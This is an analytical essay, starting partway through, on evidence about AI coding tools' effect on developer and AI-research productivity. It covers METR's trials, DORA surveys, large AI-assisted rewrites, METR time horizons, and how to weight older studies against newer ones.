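Kwa's estimated gains barely change because he assumes that researchers divide their time in the best possible way. With σ at 0.5, code alone is of limited use, so researchers would move most of their hours from coding to other work, which would produce most of the benefit. The last column applies the same formula without that assumption. If researchers had kept coding for half the day, the same eightfold rise in code would multiply output by 1.78 at σ = 0.5 and by only 1.34 at σ = 0.3. The conclusion that output more than doubled therefore depends on how Anthropic's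 staff now spend their time, which Kwa suggests the company should measure.

He also considered that some code matters more than other code. AI probably speeds up routine scripts more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, and under reasonable assumptions about this difference, the gain falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

The main weakness of the estimate is that the same work may now take more lines of code than it did in 2024. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code were padded to the same degree, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4x, and Kwa's estimate of the gain would be between 1.84x and 2.08x. He doubts that padding explains much more than that. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and then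 rose to 5.8 times and 8 times over the next two quarters. A change in verbosity is unlikely to have caused most of that later growth.

Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5x from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, agreed that a doubling was plausible but objected to concluding so much from one measure. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and that about half of what remains might have very little value. That would leave around 2.5 times as much useful code, which is a gain of 1.6x by Kwa's simplest formula.

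Rush seems right that Kwa's result is uncertain. Each of Kwa's steps is reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the padding, the share of useless code or the use of time, and moderate errors in two of these would bring the result below 2x. It is much harder to explain the evidence if there was no increase at all.

### From research output to the pace of AI progress

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, though they thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025.

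In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). This figure is not independent evidence because it is derived from METR's estimates, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

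Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7x pace of progress is a much bigger effect than a 1.7x gain in employee productivity. A company improves its models with both labour and computing power, so speeding up labour alone speeds up progress by less. Kwa cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress equals the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a 1.7x pace would need researchers to work about 2.6 times as fast, and a 2x pace about 3.5 times.

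Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, derives a far higher figure from the same METR assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A model's abilities depend on training compute and on better methods, so to double overall progress without extra compute, Anthropic would have to find better methods two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in that search, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or about 4x to 9x. Because researchers use up the easier discoveries first, sustaining the pace after several months might require about 10x.

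Cotra notes that the 10x estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain from internal models at about 12x. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 10x depends on a chain of assumptions that Cotra calls very uncertain, and the 12x is the kind of self-report that METR's own work gives reason to discount. A developer at another company can't use either number to predict the effect of buying a coding agent, since Anthropic's staff have stronger models than the public does and have rebuilt their work around them.

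These estimates have also moved quickly. In April, Anthropic described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that about six weeks before METR's assessment, the company's report on Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Less than three months before their November update, the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November at less than 4%.

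### DORA's surveys and delivery speed

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys technology workers every year about how their organisations build and release software. It looks for statistical links between AI use and both throughput (roughly how much change a team delivers and how quickly) and instability (how often those changes fail or need urgent repair).

In the 2024 edition, each 25% rise in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower stability, but 7.5% better documentation, according to DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*.

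A year later, DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reported that AI adoption now improved throughput, reversing the previous year's finding, but still made delivery less stable. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) reported nearly 5,000 respondents and summed up the main finding as AI amplifying what was already there, so that strong teams improved and struggling teams' problems grew.

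When TechTarget (2025) asked about the change, Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, credited better models and more reasonable expectations, among other things. Better models are a plausible cause, since coding agents had spread between the two surveys. But the share of respondents using AI also rose from 76% to 90%, so the people being compared had changed too. DORA's figures are associations in survey answers, and well-run teams may both deliver faster and adopt AI sooner. The 1.5% drop was also small enough that a minor change could turn it into a rise.

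DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment from AI. According to this summary, the report describes a "J curve" in which productivity dips for one to three months after adoption and then climbs. Studies of GitHub data found the opposite pattern, a burst of commits in the first weeks that partly faded. Both could be true, because an individual can produce more code from the first day while the organisation takes months to adapt its testing and review.

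Instability is still the main problem in the May report. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) quotes increases of 242% in incidents per pull request and nearly 60% in monthly incidents, and a rise in the share of failed changes from 5% to 6%. These numbers can't all describe the same teams. If incidents per pull request had more than tripled while total incidents rose by 60%, the number of pull requests would have roughly halved, yet the post also reports that teams completed more tasks. The increase in instability is consistent with DORA's earlier editions and Spotify's review of its controls, but its size is uncertain.

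### Two very large rewrites

Engineers have also published accounts of single projects that would have seemed out of reach a year earlier. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had about 535,000 lines, and the move took one engineer supervising Claude 11 days.

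GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026). One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer thought the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. That would imply a speed-up of about 3x to 7x in calendar time, and a larger saving in labour.

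These accounts are useful in the same way as a medical case report, which can prove from one patient that recovery is possible but can't show how many patients would recover. They are strong evidence against the idea that agents can't handle large codebases, which METR had considered a likely reason for the slowdown in early 2025.

Reports of projects like Bun's port can't give an average effect, partly because rewrites suit AI unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one has to do, so engineers can run both and compare the results. This check matters because Bun's port covered nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully. Engineers have no such check when they add a feature that customers have described vaguely.

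Nobody did the same rewrite without AI, either, so the figure of a year or two at GitHub is another self-report, from someone with reason to be proud of the result. Both projects also became known because they succeeded. A team that gave up and went back to its old code would have been much less likely to write about it. To estimate how much AI speeds up rewrites, researchers would need a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would end, including those later abandoned.

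## How to weigh a study by the models it tested

METR's first trial measured a speed of 0.84x, while an estimate by the engineer behind GitHub's rewrite implies 3x to 7x. The two projects differed in their models, tools, people, and kinds of work. Averaging their results would be meaningless, so anyone making a decision has to work out which results come from conditions like their own.

### Matching a study to a case

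To weigh a study, a reader should record five facts: which models and tools people used, when the researchers collected the data, how experienced the users were, what type of task they did, and what outcome the researchers measured. For example, a manager at an insurance company who is deciding in December 2026 whether to buy Claude Code for her 40 developers could compare these facts with her own team's situation.

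| | METR's first trial | The manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Models and tools | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor | Fable 5.2 in Claude Code |
| Dates | February to June 2025 | From January 2027 |
| Users | An average of five years on their projects; 44% had used Cursor | Most joined within two years; all have used Copilot, few have used agents |
| Tasks | Fixes and features, mostly under two hours, in open-source projects | Changes to forms and reports in an old claims system |
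| Outcome | Minutes per task | Features that customers receive each quarter |

Every row differs. Newer models and less familiar code suggest a larger gain than METR measured, but the difference in outcome suggests a smaller one, because a team that writes each change faster may still wait for reviewers. The manager therefore can't use the 19% to estimate the effect on her own team. Chen and Stratton's revised study is a closer match, since it covers agents in companies up to August 2026 and counts resolved issues, which rose by 13.7%. But that figure averages over agents that firms adopted well before Fable 5.2 came out.

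When researchers don't name the models, the study's dates can narrow them down. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tracked Claude Code at Microsoft from 5 January to 29 April 2026, so engineers who used Anthropic's newest Opus model probably had Opus 4.5 at first and Opus 4.6 from February. This doesn't work for Google's trial, because outsiders don't know when the company changed the models behind its internal tools.

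The next table shows the same check for the main studies and for a trial on learning from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026).

| Study | Data collected | Models and tools tested | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | May to June 2022 | GitHub Copilot on OpenAI's Codex model | February 2023 |
| Cui and colleagues | September 2022 to December 2023 | GitHub Copilot, before and after a change of model | Working paper 2024, journal 2026 |
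| Paradis and colleagues | June to July 2024 | Google's internal tools, unnamed models | October 2024 |
| Borg and colleagues | October 2024 to January 2025 | Copilot, ChatGPT, Cursor and others, unnamed models | 2025 |
| METR, first trial | February to June 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor | July 2025 |
| METR, repeat trial | From August 2025 | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex, unnamed models | February 2026 |
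| Shen and Tamkin | Between May 2024 and January 2026 | GPT-4o in a chat sidebar | January 2026 |
| Demirer and colleagues, agents | February 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Code (up to Opus 4.5), Codex, Copilot's agents | May 2026 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | January to April 2026 | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, unnamed models | 2026 |
| Chen and Stratton, revised | January 2021 to August 2026 | Every assistant and agent that the firms adopted | November 2026 |
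| METR, fixed-task pilot | 2026 | Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | November 2026 |

### How old a new result can be

A study's publication date is often a poor guide to the age of the tools it tested. METR published its first trial unusually quickly, about a month after collecting the last data. Cui and colleagues' company experiments ended in 2023, and the results appeared in a journal in 2026. Peer review may have improved the analysis, but the article still describes an autocomplete tool from before the first coding agents. Citing it as "a 2026 study" makes the evidence seem about three years newer than it is.

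News coverage adds to the delay. Articles in July 2026 were still repeating the 19% slowdown, sixteen months after developers had finished most of the tasks and five months after METR published its repeat trial.

The model a study tested can be hard to find, as in Shen and Tamkin's trial, released in January 2026. One researcher was an Anthropic employee and the other was a fellow in the company's safety programme. Anthropic's summary describes an AI assistant in a sidebar without naming the model, and many readers would assume it was a recent Claude. The paper identifies it as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

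The trial tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave a randomly chosen half access to an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with Trio, then took a quiz on it without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39).

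The age of the model doesn't explain the missing time saving, though a reader in December 2026 could easily assume it does. GPT-4o could already write complete, correct code for both tasks. Participants had to type their requests into a chat window, and some spent up to 11 minutes doing so. The four who let the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged only 39% on the quiz. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. The researchers then added syntax hints to the main trial, which made the tasks easier to do by hand.

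Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning at least as much, since agents require even less from the person. That's plausible and fits the scores of the four participants who delegated everything, but the trial didn't test an agent. The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, and participants had no reason to learn Trio beyond a flat payment of $150. The trial is therefore decent evidence that handing over unfamiliar work reduces understanding in the short run, but poor evidence about how much time current tools save.

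### How far the models moved between studies

Dates show that the models changed, but not by how much. One rough measure is METR's "time horizon", which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped to introduce in March 2025. METR pays skilled people to do a set of self-contained software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

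chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

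| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon | Connection with the productivity studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes | The most common model in METR's first trial |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Came out as METR's repeat trial began |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Available for the last weeks of Demirer and colleagues' agent data |
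| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | The older model in METR's fixed-task pilot |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | None yet |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for the two Opus models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the last row, citing a report in The Information on the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about 48-fold in 20 months, doubling every 3.6 months, which matches Faisal's rate.

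In the early-2025 trial, developers expected the average task to take nearly two hours by hand, more than twice the horizon listed in the table for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By the end of the year, the best model's horizon was much longer than those tasks. This is a reason, independent of any productivity data, to expect the 19% figure to be out of date.

The values at the top are much less certain than those at the bottom. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) expanded the benchmark to 228 tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and used estimates for the rest. It later warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues' update added much longer tasks, so the working-week figure also comes from a different set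 of tasks than the earlier figures.

Comparisons between models' time horizons are more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error in those times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but it would shift all the models together. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

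Equal multiples of time horizon don't always mean equal progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The revised curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. The models that developers used in 2025 were mostly in the steeper range, so the sixfold rise in time horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 probably reflects a substantial improvement.

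### Why a longer horizon is not a speed multiple

A 48-fold longer horizon doesn't make developers anywhere near 48 times as productive. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task that would take her five hours. She needs 20 minutes to describe it and 40 to check the result, so she saves four hours if the agent succeeds and loses one if it fails and she has to start again by hand.

| Agent's chance of success | Her average time | Speed multiple |
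|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours | 1.4x |
| 80% | 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 hours | 2.5x |
| 100% | 1 hour | 5x |

The multiple on this task can't go above 5x, however capable the agent becomes, unless she spends less time describing and checking the work. An agent that can handle longer tasks could raise the multiple by letting her hand over a 20-hour task with the same hour of attention. But few developers have a queue of clearly described 20-hour tasks, and bigger changes usually take longer to check.

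METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who could recognise the tasks it always failed would do better, because she would lose no time trying the model on them. METR's time horizon doesn't measure whether developers can do this.

METR's human times are also long for someone who knows the code, because the people it timed were seeing each task for the first time, like new hires or freelancers. A maintainer with five years on a project might need only half an hour for a task METR timed at two hours, so the agent would need to be far better to save that person time.

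The benchmark also consists of tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR's researchers found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Newer tests of messier work show the same gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report in MIT Technology Review that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong, of the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A model can fall short of that demanding standard and still save its users a lot of time.

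*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated estimates of METR's time horizon with the length of task that OpenAI and Google report the same models can handle with 80% success in their own internal work. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The title goes too far, because the horizons are extrapolated rather than measured by METR, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But the comparison is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a developer can hand over at work.

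### A worked example with METR's two estimates

The horizon is a reason to give older results less weight, but it doesn't determine how much less. One way to make the weighting explicit is to combine an old and a new estimate with a formula that allows for change between them. METR's two results for its original developers, a 19% increase in task time in early 2025 and an 18% reduction later that year, can illustrate this.

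The calculation uses logarithms, so that a doubling and a halving count equally. The logarithm of 1.19 is 0.174 and that of 0.82 is −0.198. The standard error (SE), which measures how much chance could have moved each estimate, follows from the width of METR's 95% intervals:

SE = (log of upper limit − log of lower limit) / 3.92

The standard error of the log change in task time is 0.079 for the early trial, whose interval runs from +2% to +39%, and 0.144 for the later one, whose interval runs from −38% to +9%. The usual way to pool two estimates is to weight each by its precision, 1/SE². The weights are about 160 and 48, so the early trial gets 77% of the total weight, and the pooled result is a 9% increase in task time.

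That would be sensible if both trials had measured the same thing. But the tools changed in between, so the early trial is an imprecise guide to late 2025 even if it was a perfect guide to early 2025. The remedy is to add a "drift variance", τ², to the older result:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Setting τ to 0.2 means assuming that the true effect typically changed by about 20% between the trials, in either direction. The older result's weight falls from 160 to about 22, and the pooled estimate becomes an 8% reduction in task time, with an interval from a 27% reduction to a 16% increase.

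| Assumed drift (τ) | Weight on the early-2025 result | Pooled change in task time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | +9% | −5% to +25% |
| 0.1 | 56% | +1% | −16% to +22% |
| 0.2 | 31% | −8% | −27% to +16% |
| 0.4 | 11% | −15% | −35% to +11% |

Whether the answer is positive or negative depends on τ, and METR's data don't determine its value. If drift and chance were the only causes of the difference between the two results, that difference would suggest a τ of about 0.33. But one pair of trials is a very poor basis for that estimate, and METR also changed the pay and lost six of the sixteen developers.

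These figures are an illustration and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate of AI's effect. The formula treats the trials as independent, although ten people took part in both, and it doesn't correct for selection. The later trial has the worse design, because developers withheld tasks and refused to take part. Adding the same allowance of 0.2 to the later result to account for selection moves the pooled estimate to +1%, with an interval from −26% to +39%. This adjustment is still too crude, because it allows equally for errors in both directions, while METR thinks the missing data hide a larger speedup.

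The pooled figure also describes late 2025, so applying it to December 2026 means allowing for at least another year of change. Adding a second drift of 0.2 leaves the estimate at −8% but widens the interval to between −42% and +45%. Someone who expects better models to help could shift the centre towards a saving, but that shift would be based on their expectation, not on the trials. Together, the two trials provide little information about the size of the effect of current tools.

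### Which findings date quickly

Effect sizes go out of date fastest because they depend on everything in the five-row comparison. This applies to gains as well as slowdowns. Anyone who dismisses the 19% slowdown because it came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet has more reason to dismiss Peng and colleagues' 55.8% speedup, which came from Codex, a model about three and a half years older.

The gain from adopting a new tool can shrink over time even as tools improve, because the alternative improves too. If a task takes 60 minutes unaided, 48 with autocomplete and 36 with an agent, a team that already has autocomplete saves 12 minutes by buying the agent. That is 25% of its current time, but a trial comparing the agent with unaided work would show a 40% saving. Very few professional teams now work without any AI, so trials with an unaided control group apply to fewer buyers.

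Findings about which developers gain from AI also go out of date quickly. METR's experts lost time partly because they knew their code better than the model did, and that advantage shrinks as models get better at reading large codebases. Studies from the autocomplete years were already inconsistent. Paradis and colleagues found that engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI, while Cui and colleagues saw hints of larger gains for juniors. Agents that complete whole tasks change the question again, because the gain then depends on how well a person describes and checks the work. Product rankings go out of date even faster, since one model release can reverse them.

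People's own estimates of how much time AI tools save them remained unreliable over four years, even though the tools changed greatly. Freelancers in 2022 underestimated the time they had saved, METR's developers in 2025 thought they had saved time when they had lost it, and respondents to METR's 2026 survey gave inconsistent answers.

Selection problems also persist as models change, and better tools make them worse by giving developers more reason to refuse to work without AI. A researcher planning a trial in 2027 can therefore learn more from METR's account of why its repeat trial failed than from either of METR's estimates.

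The gap between code written and software finished appeared with autocomplete and again with agents, which suggests a lasting cause in review and other human work. But its size has changed, as the two versions of Chen and Stratton's paper show.

### "The next model will fix it"

Discounting old results is open to abuse. If people blame every slowdown or small gain on an outdated model, no study can ever count against AI tools, because studies take months to run and a newer model will always have come out by then. A sceptic can likewise dismiss every gain as a novelty effect that will soon fade.

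There is some reason to expect newer models to help developers more. Time horizons grew quickly, commits among early Claude Code users jumped after Opus 4.5 came out, and people in METR's November pilot worked faster with the newer model. But a better model addresses only some of the problems in these studies. It can fix wrong code, but it can't make developers' self-estimates accurate, and it makes them less willing to join a control group. So the first thing to check before dismissing a study for testing an older model is whether its finding depended on the model at all.

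The second is whether anyone committed to a prediction before seeing the result. For example, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

Cotra's forecast missed in the other direction. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The working week reported in November is at the top of the January range and far below the March guess, although METR had changed its tasks by then and the year isn't over. Both writers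 gave a number and a date, so readers can see how far off they were and in which direction.

Predictions about productivity have mostly been vague. In 2025, METR's researchers wrote that developers like those in their study might soon see a significant speedup, and almost any later gain would fit that prediction. A testable version might read: "In a trial that ends by June 2027, experienced maintainers using Fable 5.2 in Claude Code will complete tasks of up to two hours in their own projects in at least 25% less time than without AI." A trial as precise as METR's first one could refute this. If AI made no difference, the 95% interval for the change in completion time would typically run from about −14% to +17%, which excludes a 25% saving.

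The forecaster would also have to agree in advance that the result counts even if Anthropic releases a better model during the trial. The prediction should state how many developers can refuse or withhold tasks before the trial is void, because this happened in METR's repeat trial.

Comparing two models avoids most refusals and tests the claim about the next model more directly than a trial against unaided work. METR's pilot compared models on only one task, which was easy to score. A harder test would be to predict, before the next release, how much time the new model will save maintainers over the old one when they fix bugs in a large, old codebase, counting review time.
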